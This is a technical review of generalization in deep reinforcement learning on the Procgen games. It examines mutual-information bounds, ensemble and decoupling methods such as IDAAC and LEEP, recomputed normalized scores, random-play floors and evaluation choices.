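### What L stands for in the proof

The problem is that $L$ has two meanings. The proof starts from a lemma in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020), which bounds the generalization gap using the mutual information between the whole set of training levels and the policy trained on it. Both are random, since drawing another 200 seeds and training again would give a different set and a different policy. The mutual information measures how strongly the policy depends on that draw.

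Bertran and colleagues' lemma in turn applies a theorem from supervised learning by Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\; I(S;W)}.$$

$S$ is the training set of $n$ independent examples, and $W$ is the learning algorithm's output. The constant $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss can vary, and it can be set to $(b-a)/2$ if the loss lies between $a$ and $b$.

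For a finished agent and a fixed set of 200 levels, the estimators measure how well a frame's features identify the level the agent is in, rather than how much they reveal about the set as a whole. Garcin and colleagues (2023) make this substitution explicitly by writing the information about the set in terms of the identities of its individual levels. The result can never exceed ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, whereas information about the whole set can be far larger. Choosing 200 seeds from the $2^{32}$ in the original CoinRun release involves about 3,570 nats.

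The proof also replaces the policy with the actor's features, citing the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal can't add information about its source. The inequality applies during play, when an action can't reveal more about the current level than the features used to choose it. But the original lemma concerns the whole trained policy, which includes both the encoder and the layers that turn its features into actions. Those layers also learn from the training levels, and can memorize them even if the encoder has random, untrained weights and so contains no information about which levels were drawn.

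How much the features reveal about the level doesn't determine how much the agent depends on its training set. A hand-written maze solver that takes the raw image as its features has the maximum $I(Z;L)$, because the image identifies every level. But the solver doesn't depend on the training set, so it has no generalization gap on average. The lookup table that passes on only "jump" or "run" can have an $I(Z;L)$ of zero, yet it depends heavily on the training set and fails on new levels.

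Xu and Raginsky's theorem still gives a lower bound on how much information a policy trained on Maze contains about its training set. Returns range from 0 to 10, so $\sigma$ is 5, and with 200 levels the generalization gap, averaged over random sets of levels, is at most half the square root of that information. If the average gap is 3.6, the policy must contain at least 52 nats, about ten times the most that the features of any frame could reveal about which of the 200 levels it comes from.

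The lemma by Bertran and colleagues has two smaller problems. It uses a $\sigma$ twice as large as necessary, which only makes the bound looser. It also bounds the average absolute gap, whereas the theorem it cites bounds the absolute value of the average gap. Xu and Raginsky prove a separate result for the average absolute gap, with an extra ln 2 added to the information.

Ideally, one would measure how much information the policy contains about its whole set of training levels, but this would be difficult because each training run provides only one pair of a level set and a policy. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that a network's weights may contain information about the training data that its predictions don't use, so this measure could also overstate overfitting. Estimates of $I(Z;L)$ remain useful for comparing agents, but a low estimate doesn't guarantee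 a small generalization gap.

### Instance-agnostic ensembles

Bertran and colleagues also propose a way to make a policy depend less on its training levels. They start from the fact that an instance, their term for a training level, always responds in the same way to the same sequence of actions. An agent that plays an instance repeatedly can therefore memorize events that would otherwise be random.

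They illustrate this with a slot machine that has ten arms. The best arm pays out 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, so the best general policy is to always pull the best arm. But if a seed fixes all the outcomes in advance, at least one arm pays out on 99.9 percent of the steps, and an agent can memorize which arm to pull at each step. On a new seed, the memorized sequence pays out only about 51 percent of the time. In CoinRun, the agent similarly speedruns a level by taking a running jump because it remembers that there is no obstacle where it will land.

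The method splits the training levels into groups. All groups share an encoder with a memory of past frames, but each has its own policy and value outputs, which learn only from that group's levels. In training and on new levels, the agent acts on the average of the groups' action probabilities. If one of ten policies always jumps at a spot it memorized in one level and the other nine never jump there, the agent jumps there only 10 percent of the time. Invariant policy optimization also acts on an average, but it trains each domain's network to improve the averaged policy, whereas this method trains each group to improve its own policy. Because the average policy collects the data, the algorithm reweights each step by how likely the group's own policy was to take the same actions.

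Bertran and colleagues tested the method on CoinRun with 500 training levels, ten groups and 256 million frames. All agents used batch normalization.

| Method | Return on training levels | Return on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further regularization | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| Weight penalty and image masking | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Ensemble with weight penalty | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
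| Unlimited training levels, weight penalty | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The ensemble uses the same weight penalty as the agent in the second row, so the fairest estimate of its benefit is the rise from 7.49 to 8.23. That rise is almost half the difference between the second row and training on unlimited levels. The reported uncertainties are about 0.2, so the ensemble's lead over image masking is less certain.

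Having the average policy collect shared data seems to matter. When each group's policy collected its own data instead, the ensemble did worse on unseen levels, and the weights of the groups' policies ended up much less alike. On training levels that both agents solved, the ensemble took an average of 2.7 more steps than the unregularized agent, and the agent with unlimited levels took 4.7 more. These averages are consistent with less speedrunning, although the differences varied widely between levels.

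The researchers did not estimate either kind of information, so the experiment doesn't show that the ensemble generalizes better because its policy depends less on the training set. They did measure how far each policy's average action probabilities were from those of the agent with unlimited levels. On unseen levels, the weight penalty alone reduced this distance from 0.57 to 0.19 but raised the return by only 0.02. The ensemble reduced it further, to 0.10, and raised the return by another 0.74.

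## Results on the sixteen Procgen games

The ensemble of Bertran and colleagues improved scores in CoinRun, but results from one game are weak evidence about the other fifteen. Raileanu and Fergus made the widest direct comparison that includes decoupling and an adversary. They trained nine algorithms on every Procgen game in easy mode, with ten random seeds each, and reported scores on each game for seven of the algorithms.

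Like PPO, DAAC and IDAAC, the other four of the seven methods need no domain labels. Mixreg trains the agent on blends of two observations. PLR, the value-loss sampling method from *Prioritized Level Replay*, changes only the choice of the next level. UCB-DrAC alters the images, penalizes any resulting changes in the outputs of the policy and the value function, and learns during training which kind of alteration helps most. PPG is phasic policy gradient. For these four, Raileanu and Fergus used the best settings earlier researchers had found on Procgen.

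The other two algorithms did much worse. On unseen levels, Rand-FM, which passes images through a random convolutional network, reached 78.0 percent of PPO's score, and IBAC-SNI, which combines an information bottleneck with injected noise, reached 102.9 percent. The settings for both came from CoinRun alone, so poor tuning on the other games may explain part of the gap.

### Seven methods on unseen levels

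The table gives average returns on unseen levels for eleven of the sixteen games.

| Game | PPO | Mixreg | PLR | UCB-DrAC | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| Climber | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
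| StarPilot | 24.9 | 32.4 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 47.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

IDAAC's largest gains over PPO are in BigFish, where it scores five times as much, and Plunder, where it scores four and a half times as much. In CaveFlyer and Maze, the two methods differ by only 0.1, well within the variation between runs. IDAAC has the highest average outright in four of the sixteen games (BigFish, Plunder, Climber and CoinRun) and ties with UCB-DrAC for the highest in Heist.

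PPG beats IDAAC in StarPilot, Chaser, Leaper, CaveFlyer and BossFight, and loses to it in the other eleven games. UCB-DrAC beats IDAAC in Dodgeball and Maze. The differences between IDAAC and DAAC are mostly small. IDAAC leads DAAC by 0.7 points in BigFish, 0.6 in StarPilot and 2.6 in Plunder, but only the Plunder lead is more than twice its standard error.

### Better generalization or better learning

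An agent may score higher on unseen levels because it memorizes less or because it has learned the game better. Returns on training levels help distinguish these explanations.

| Game | PPO, training / unseen | PPG, training / unseen | IDAAC, training / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
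| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Chaser | 4.1 / 3.5 | 10.7 / 9.8 | 7.5 / 6.8 |

In Plunder, PPO did badly on the training levels too, and its generalization gap of 0.9 was smaller than IDAAC's 1.3. IDAAC's large lead there comes from learning the game, which PPO failed to do in 25 million steps, not from memorizing less. In BigFish, IDAAC improved both learning and generalization, more than doubling PPO's training return and narrowing the gap from 5.5 to 3.3.

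Climber is the clearest case of better generalization. PPG and IDAAC reached the same return on training levels, but on new levels PPG lost almost three quarters of it and IDAAC lost less than a fifth.

In the five games where PPG leads, it scores higher than IDAAC on both training and unseen levels, although IDAAC has the smaller generalization gap in all five. For new levels of StarPilot, one of these games, PPG would be the better choice despite its larger gap.

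The same comparison isn't possible for PLR because its training scores in the published table look wrong. They are lower than its scores on unseen levels in thirteen games, and in StarPilot the table lists 2.6 for training levels and 27.9 for unseen ones. Relative to PPO's, the training scores in the table average about 71 percent, but Raileanu and Fergus report an overall training score of 106.7 percent for PLR.

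### Recomputing the PPO-normalized score

To compare methods across all games, researchers usually divide each method's score by PPO's. *Prioritized Level Replay* gives an exact rule. For each training run, the researchers divide the average return in a game by PPO's average return over all its runs, then average these ratios over the games. The reported score and its standard deviation are taken across runs. Since PPO's average is the same number for every run, the order of averaging makes no difference, and the result must equal

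$$\frac{100}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16}\frac{\bar R_g}{\bar R_g^{\,\text{PPO}}},$$

where $\bar R_g$ is the method's average return in game $g$.

Raileanu and Fergus report PPO-normalized scores without giving a formula. The table compares their scores with the results of this rule. The second column of numbers uses the PPO scores from their paper, and the third uses those from *Prioritized Level Replay*, which come from separate runs in the same easy-mode setting. The last column uses the same PPO scores as the second but leaves out BigFish and Plunder.

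| Method | Reported | Recomputed | With the other PPO scores | Without BigFish and Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixreg | 114.6 | 118.8 | 113.5 | 114.0 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 133.7 | 128.1 | 119.8 |
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 135.7 | 129.5 | 125.9 |
| PPG | 152.2 | 150.3 | 143.3 | 130.5 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 169.0 | 163.5 | 130.4 |
| IDAAC | 163.7 | 176.2 | 170.6 | 133.7 |

The published scores for individual games imply about 176 for IDAAC, 12.5 points more than the reported figure. Rounding could explain at most about 3 of those points. Using the other PPO scores gives the reported figure for PLR and comes close for DAAC and Mixreg, but the results differ from the reported figures by 7 points for IDAAC, 9 for PPG and 10 for UCB-DrAC.

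Two other common ways of averaging don't reproduce the reported aggregate either. Dividing the sum of IDAAC's sixteen scores by the sum of PPO's gives 151, and the geometric mean of the ratios is 153. The aggregate may come from different runs than the table of individual games, or use a baseline that the paper doesn't list, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

The discrepancy changes the margins between the six methods but not their order, which is the same in the first three columns. IDAAC leads DAAC by 1.4 points in the reported scores and by 7.2 in the recomputed ones. BigFish and Plunder account for about 60 percent of the 7.2-point lead.

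The choice of PPO runs as the baseline can affect a relative score as much as the method does. In Chaser, PPO averaged 3.5 in one paper and 5.2 in the other, so IDAAC's score of 6.8 is 194 percent of the first baseline and 131 percent of the second.

### How much two games contribute

BigFish and Plunder account for 61 percent of IDAAC's recomputed improvement over PPO. Without these two games, IDAAC's average falls from 176 to 134, its lead over PPG shrinks from 26 points to 3, and PPG and DAAC become practically equal.

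Leaving out these two games is somewhat unfair to IDAAC, because it does best on them. A fairer method is to drop each algorithm's four highest and four lowest ratios and average the remaining eight. This gives 133 for IDAAC, 129 for DAAC and 128 for PPG. On a typical game, all three improve on PPO by roughly 30 percent and differ little from one another.

Ratios also exaggerate progress in games where PPO scores close to nothing. In Dodgeball, IDAAC scores twice as high as PPO, which counts as 200 percent. But Cobbe and colleagues put the trivially achievable score at 1.5 and the maximum at 19. On that scale, PPO covers less than 1 percent of the range and IDAAC about 10 percent. Doubling a low score in Dodgeball adds more to the average than raising CoinRun from 8.6 to 9.4, even though the CoinRun gain closes 57 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

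Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend normalizing by these minimum and maximum scores instead of by PPO's scores. For eight of the games, including BigFish but not Plunder, the average score on unseen levels, as a share of this range, is 0.37 for PPO, 0.46 for UCB-DrAC, 0.48 for PPG, 0.52 for DAAC and 0.54 for IDAAC. The methods rank in the same order as before, and the lead over PPO is still substantial. IDAAC's lead over PPG is modest, at about 5 percent of the range.

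### Intervals in place of single numbers

Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed the individual runs from Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, ten for each game and method. They plotted the share of all runs that exceeds each score and found that PPO-normalized scores have a heavy tail, with a few games producing very high values that dominate the mean.

The confidence intervals come from a stratified bootstrap. Each repetition draws ten runs with replacement from a method's ten runs in each game, then computes the aggregate score across games. The middle 95 percent of the scores from many thousands of repetitions form the interval. Drawing separately within each game keeps the mix of games constant, so the interval reflects variation between training runs. It doesn't cover how the methods would do on other games.

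They also ask how likely a method is to beat another on a randomly chosen game:

$$P(X>Y) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16} P(X_g > Y_g),$$

where $X_g$ and $Y_g$ are the scores of one run of each method in game $g$. Two equally good methods get 50 percent.

UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50 percent probability of beating PLR, even though its reported PPO-normalized score is 11 points higher. It scores much higher than PLR in Dodgeball and slightly lower in many other games. Agarwal and colleagues add that some of the improvements claimed in the Procgen literature were only 50 to 70 percent likely by this measure.

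If each method's scores are normally distributed within a game, a rough estimate from the published means and standard deviations is that a run of IDAAC beats a run of PPO about 91 percent of the time, a run of PPG 66 percent of the time, and a run of DAAC 61 percent of the time. The improvement over PPO is reliable, but a developer choosing between IDAAC and PPG for a new game would have only moderately good reason to prefer IDAAC. These percentages ignore the size of each win, so they should be used alongside average scores.

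Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of runs pooled across all games and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme games than the ordinary mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

### What a random player scores

None of these comparisons shows how much an agent could score without any skill. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this with the random floor, the return of a player that picks each of the fifteen actions with equal probability.

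For each of the study's eight games, Keshari trained six PPO agents (two encoders with three seeds each) for 8 million steps on 200 easy-mode levels. Every agent then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 unseen levels. To keep the comparison fair, the random player faced the same levels.

Keshari also tested every agent with both sampled and greedy actions. A sampled action is drawn from the policy's probabilities, as in training, while a greedy action is always the most probable one. The table gives the average returns on unseen levels.

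| Game | Random floor | PPO, sampled actions | PPO, greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, PPO scored clearly above random play in five games. In BigFish and BossFight, the six agents' scores varied too much for a firm conclusion. In Heist, PPO's score was indistinguishable from that of random play. Each Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the scores imply that the trained agents finished about 29 percent of the unseen levels and the random player about 32 percent.

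More training did not help agents in Heist on unseen levels. After 25 million steps, they earned 6.94 on their 200 training levels, about twice the random floor of 3.54. On unseen levels they earned 3.00, still no better than the random floor of 3.15. These longer runs also used 256 parallel games instead of 16, so they differ from the shorter runs in more than training time.

The random-play floor also affects how to interpret a generalization gap. In Heist, the random player scored 0.39 higher on the training levels than on the unseen ones. It had learned nothing, so this gap reflects either chance or slightly easier training levels, and an agent's gap of 0.39 in this game would not be evidence of memorization.

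### IDAAC against the floor

IDAAC's score of 3.5 in Heist is only 0.35, or about 1.4 standard errors, above the floor that Keshari measured. PPO (2.5) and PPG (2.8) scored below that floor in the comparison by Raileanu and Fergus. IDAAC's PPO-normalized score in Heist is 140 percent, but that may be the ratio of a chance-level score to one slightly below chance.

This comparison is only indicative because the test set-ups differ. Raileanu and Fergus tested on the full range of levels, normalized rewards during training and ran 64 parallel games. Keshari tested on 100 fixed levels and didn't normalize rewards. Nobody measured a random player with the test program that produced IDAAC's score. However, the trivially achievable score that Cobbe and colleagues set for Heist, using a policy trained without seeing the screen, is also 3.5, which supports the same reading.

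In CoinRun, by contrast, IDAAC's 9.4 and PPO's 8.6 are both far above the floor of 3.28 and above the stricter minimum of 5. IDAAC improves on PPO by 15 percent when scores are measured from the floor, compared with 9 percent in the raw scores. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, and zero is an arbitrary starting point in a game such as FruitBot, where random play scores below zero.

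Beating the random player is a weak requirement. In Dodgeball, the PPO agents in Keshari's study did so reliably with 1.09 points, but a policy can earn 1.5 without seeing the screen. The agents were also weaker than usual. On the scale of Cobbe and colleagues, they averaged 19 percent of the range on unseen levels, though reward normalization or more parallel games might have raised this. The eight games do not include Plunder, Climber or Maze. Keshari wrote the plan for the statistical tests after an initial analysis of the same agents, so he describes the result as a confirmatory reanalysis.

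### Sampled and greedy play

The choice between sampled and greedy actions can reverse a conclusion. In Miner, six agents scored five times as high as a random policy when they sampled their actions, but only about half as high as a random policy when they played greedily. In FruitBot, greedy play was better for all six agents. No single correction factor can therefore convert one kind of score into the other across games.

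A likely reason greedy play fails is that the agent gets stuck. For example, an agent facing a boulder might assign 30 percent probability to pushing right and slightly less to each alternative. If the push doesn't work, a greedy agent repeats it forever, while an agent that samples its actions soon tries something else, as does a random player.

Procgen's action set is a second possible reason. In Miner, three of the fifteen actions move the agent left and three others move it right. An agent could assign 20 percent to each of the three left actions and 25 percent to a single right action, so that it favored left by 60 percent to 25, but greedy play would still go right. To test this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable move. Scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, and the change brought no significant improvement in any game,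 so the first reason seems the better one. The test isn't decisive, because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

Keshari then checked which rule the field uses by reading the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample actions for PPO-type agents. In nine, the test code makes no explicit choice. DAAC's code, for example, samples because that is a function's default setting. Scores produced with the code for DAAC, PLR and UCB-DrAC are therefore for agents that sample their actions.

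The projects also differ in when they measure test scores. The code for DAAC, PLR and UCB-DrAC tests a finished agent. Six others, including the original Procgen code and Mixreg's, compute test scores during training as a running average over recent episodes. That average mixes several versions of the policy, so it can understate the final agent's performance if scores are still rising. Copying such a score into a table of finished agents adds a difference unrelated to the method.

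Unless the seed for selecting test levels is fixed, two tests of the same agents could lead to opposite conclusions about statistical significance. When Keshari compared two encoders in Heist on three selections of test levels, the p-value for the difference on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

### Copied and repeated baselines

The difference between two research groups' results on the same experiment gives a sense of how precise a PPO-normalized score is. The table compares the scores from Raileanu and Fergus with those from other papers.

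| Method | Raileanu and Fergus | Other paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 128.3 | 128.3 (*Prioritized Level Replay*) | 0 |
| Mixreg | 114.6 | 113.8 (*Prioritized Level Replay*) | 0.8 |
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 129.8 (*Prioritized Level Replay*) | 9.9 |
| PPG | 152.2 | 160.3 (Moon and colleagues) | −8.1 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 136.7 (Moon and colleagues) | 25.6 |

PLR's average scores on unseen levels are identical in the two papers for all sixteen games, as is the standard deviation of its overall score. Independent runs would not agree to the last digit in every game, so the numbers almost certainly come from the same runs, and the agreement does not count as a successful replication. Raileanu and Fergus, however, write that they trained all baselines in their own set-up. The scores for Mixreg and UCB-DrAC differ between the papers, and each paper has its own PPO runs.

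Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed the original runs, so their work isn't a replication either. It can show how uncertain the results of those runs are, but it would not reveal a favourable choice of settings or an error in the code.

The DAAC experiment by Moon and colleagues is an independent test of decoupling with an advantage output. DAAC still beat PPO by a wide margin, but the gain was much smaller than originally reported, and PPG overtook DAAC. This difference between papers is larger than most differences between methods within a paper. A 10-point lead over a score taken from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

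### Hard mode and other numbers of levels

In the paper that introduced DAAC and IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus report no hard-mode scores for either method. They trained both only on 200 levels and varied the number of levels only for PPO, so their results don't show whether the advantage of decoupling would shrink with 1,000 or 10,000 levels, where PPO memorizes less.

*Prioritized Level Replay* reports hard-mode results, with five runs per game, for methods that change the data instead of the features. The researchers reused their easy-mode settings to save computing time. They also ran 128 parallel games, which made each batch half as large as in earlier hard-mode work, so they warn that their baseline is not directly comparable with those results.

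| Method | Easy mode | Hard mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mixreg | 113.8 | 110.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8 | 126.6 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 135.0 |
| UCB-DrAC and PLR together | 176.4 | 182.9 |

The averages are similar in both modes, but the gains come from different games. In Plunder, the combination of UCB-DrAC and PLR scored 1.5 times as much as PPO in easy mode and 5.5 times as much in hard mode. In Dodgeball, it scored 6 times as much as PPO in easy mode and 3 times as much in hard mode. UCB-DrAC alone raised the StarPilot score by 18 percent in easy mode and doubled it in hard mode. IDAAC's large easy-mode gains in BigFish and Plunder may therefore not carry over to hard mode, and it may gain there in games where it has no advantage in easy mode.

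The easy-mode result for the combination also deserves a comparison with IDAAC. Neither of its parts uses an adversary or separate networks for the policy and value function. Against the same PPO scores, it reaches 176 percent and IDAAC 171. The two are strong in different places:

| Game | UCB-DrAC and PLR together | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 14.3 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.7 | 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.6 | 37.0 |
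| Dodgeball | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| Maze | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The combination's average depends heavily on Dodgeball and would fall to 147 without it. But it is the only method in either paper to score well above Keshari's random floor in Heist. The two columns come from separate experiments, and Raileanu and Fergus did not include the combination in theirs.

Newer work has often changed the network architecture. Keshari cites Impoola (2025), which averages the encoder's final feature map over the whole image, and VSOP-3D (2024), which combines a larger network with a modified training algorithm. Like UCB-DrAC and PLR, both methods work without domain labels.

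### Methods that have not met in one test

Most of the methods that explicitly target domains are missing from these comparisons. Neither Sonar and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their methods on Procgen, and Roy and Konidaris tested Wasserstein domain confusion on modified games where only the appearance varied. None of these three papers compares its method with either of the other two, or with DAAC or IDAAC. Their results can't be ranked with the scores above.

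Some methods tested on ordinary Procgen levels are also hard to compare with the others. Bertran and colleagues tested their ensemble only on CoinRun and trained it about ten times as long as in easy mode, while Liu and colleagues used hard levels for half of their set. Each study shows an improvement over its own PPO baseline, but neither baseline matches the one used for IDAAC.

Running every method with the same code, levels and action rule would remove part of this problem. But the methods also need different information. Wasserstein domain confusion uses images from the test domain during training, invariant policy optimization needs a division into domains, and IDAAC needs only the order of the steps. Ordinary Procgen levels supply the order of the steps and a seed for each level. A researcher who added target images or colour themes for the first two methods would have to decide whether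 PPO and IDAAC may also train on them.

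## Games in which an invariant policy is not enough

DAAC and IDAAC raise the average score across the sixteen Procgen games, but in Maze they hardly help on new levels. The table gives average returns, out of 10, after training on 200 mazes.

| Method | Training mazes | Unseen mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| DAAC | 6.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The gap between training and test scores is 2.8 points smaller for IDAAC than for PPO, but 2.7 of those points come from IDAAC's lower training score. Its score on unseen mazes is only 0.1 points higher, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the change already appears in DAAC, which lacks the step-order adversary, so the adversary is not the main cause.

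Heist shows a similar pattern. The gap between scores on training and unseen levels falls from 4.6 points with PPO to 1.0 with IDAAC, but 2.6 points of that 3.6-point reduction come from a lower training score. IDAAC scores 3.5 on unseen levels, which is close to the score from random play.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues trained IDAAC for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper. Its return on unseen levels peaked at around 25 million steps, then stagnated or fell.

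### The argument for exploring

The same researchers argue that invariance can't be the whole answer in such games:

1. In Maze and Heist, the right move depends on the layout, and the layout identifies the level.
2. An agent that discards this information can't choose its moves well, and one that keeps it can memorize the training levels.
3. A policy that explores is harder to memorize than one that heads for a reward, because it doesn't depend on a single route per level.
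4. On a new level, the agent should therefore follow its reward-seeking policy where that policy is reliable, and explore elsewhere.

To support the second step, they trained agents with memory on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and cheese so that the screen showed only the agent's position. The agents still reached the cheese in 85 percent of the training mazes, apparently by working out from their movements which maze they were in. On new mazes they did about as well as a random policy.

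This shows that an agent can memorize levels even if a single frame reveals almost nothing about them. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary game, because hiding the walls also removes the information a general maze solver would use.

In ordinary Maze, the agent sees the whole layout, so a hand-written maze solver would be optimal in every level. An encoder could do the same planning and output only the next move, which reveals little about the level. The second step therefore rules out an encoder that ignores the layout, but not an invariant policy.

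One general policy doesn't even need to see the whole maze. Kruskal's algorithm builds mazes without loops, so a mouse that always keeps the wall on its right will eventually pass through every corridor. It needs to know only the nearby walls and its own direction. This is slow, but the mouse still earns the full 10 points if it reaches the cheese before the time limit.

### Invariance, network size or too few levels

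PPO and IDAAC don't find general solutions to Maze. If such solutions exist, the invariance method could be at fault, the network could be too small to plan a route, or 200 training mazes could be too few.

The evidence is strongest for the number of training levels. PPO scores higher on unseen mazes when it trains on more mazes, with the same network and no invariance penalty. The network can therefore represent a policy that generalizes better than the one it learns from 200 mazes.

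Network size could still limit performance on long routes, since a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of path-finding per image. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) makes a different architectural change, using three-dimensional convolutions to process several successive frames together. It argues that an agent needs to combine information over time because decisions based on single frames can be poor.

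Invariance itself is harder to blame. DAAC and IDAAC had low training scores, so they did not learn even their 200 mazes well, and DAAC has no explicit invariance penalty. Wasserstein domain confusion also did worse than PPO in hard-mode Maze, but it changes the encoder differently. Training PPO and IDAAC on 200, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, each with a small and a large network, would help separate the three explanations.

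### An unseen level as a hidden game

A developer who can't add levels can still train an agent to allow for its own mistakes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the window of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. It learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. But if it reads only 80 percent of new maps correctly, peeking would work better in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

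The map shows exactly where the otters are, but a robot that can't read it reliably is in much the same position as one that can't see the location at all. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent doesn't see everything that determines what happens next. Here the hidden part is which of several possible games the agent is playing. If $D$ is its training experience and $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of game $M$ given that experience, the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the test is

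$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in game $M$. In this formula, a "game" includes the rules for every level, seen and unseen.

If one policy is optimal in every game that remains possible, the agent can follow it. This resembles the condition in invariant policy optimization, except that it covers all the possible games instead of the training domains. Being optimal in most of the possible games isn't enough. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 95 percent of them and loses 30 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 95 percent of the games but loses 0.55 points per step on average, while an agent that never takes it loses nothing.

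The best policy often has to gather information and remember it. To show this, Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in an image. It lost a point for every wrong guess and could keep guessing for up to 20 steps. After training on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, the agent always gave the same answer to the same image. If its first guess on a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess until the steps ran out. Agents that changed their answer after a mistake did better on new images, although all the agents did equally well in training.

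Suppose only two labels are possible for an image, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. The strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | 4.0 |
| Choose at random every time, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Guess the likelier label first, then the other | 0.2 |

The last strategy is the best, but it requires the agent to remember its first guess. The second is the best without memory, and its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. Some randomness keeps a memoryless agent from repeating an error forever, as it probably does in Miner. But the researchers also prove that adding the same randomness everywhere can fail badly, so the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain.

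### Linked ensembles

Ghosh and colleagues estimate where the agent is uncertain by training several policies on different samples of the levels. Their method, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 200 levels with replacement from the 200 training levels and repeats this for each of four policies. On average, a sample contains about 126 different levels.
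2. Each policy trains with PPO on its own sample.
3. A penalty discourages each policy from differing too much from the combined policy.
4. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose three of the policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging them would give "right" a probability of 0.3, but LEEP gives it 0.5, so an action that only one policy favours still has a good chance of being tried. The averaging ensemble of Bertran and colleagues makes such an action less likely to be tried.

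In tests with 200 easy-mode levels and five seeds per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies worked worse than taking their highest probabilities. Both results support the design, although the researchers tuned the penalty's weight on Maze.

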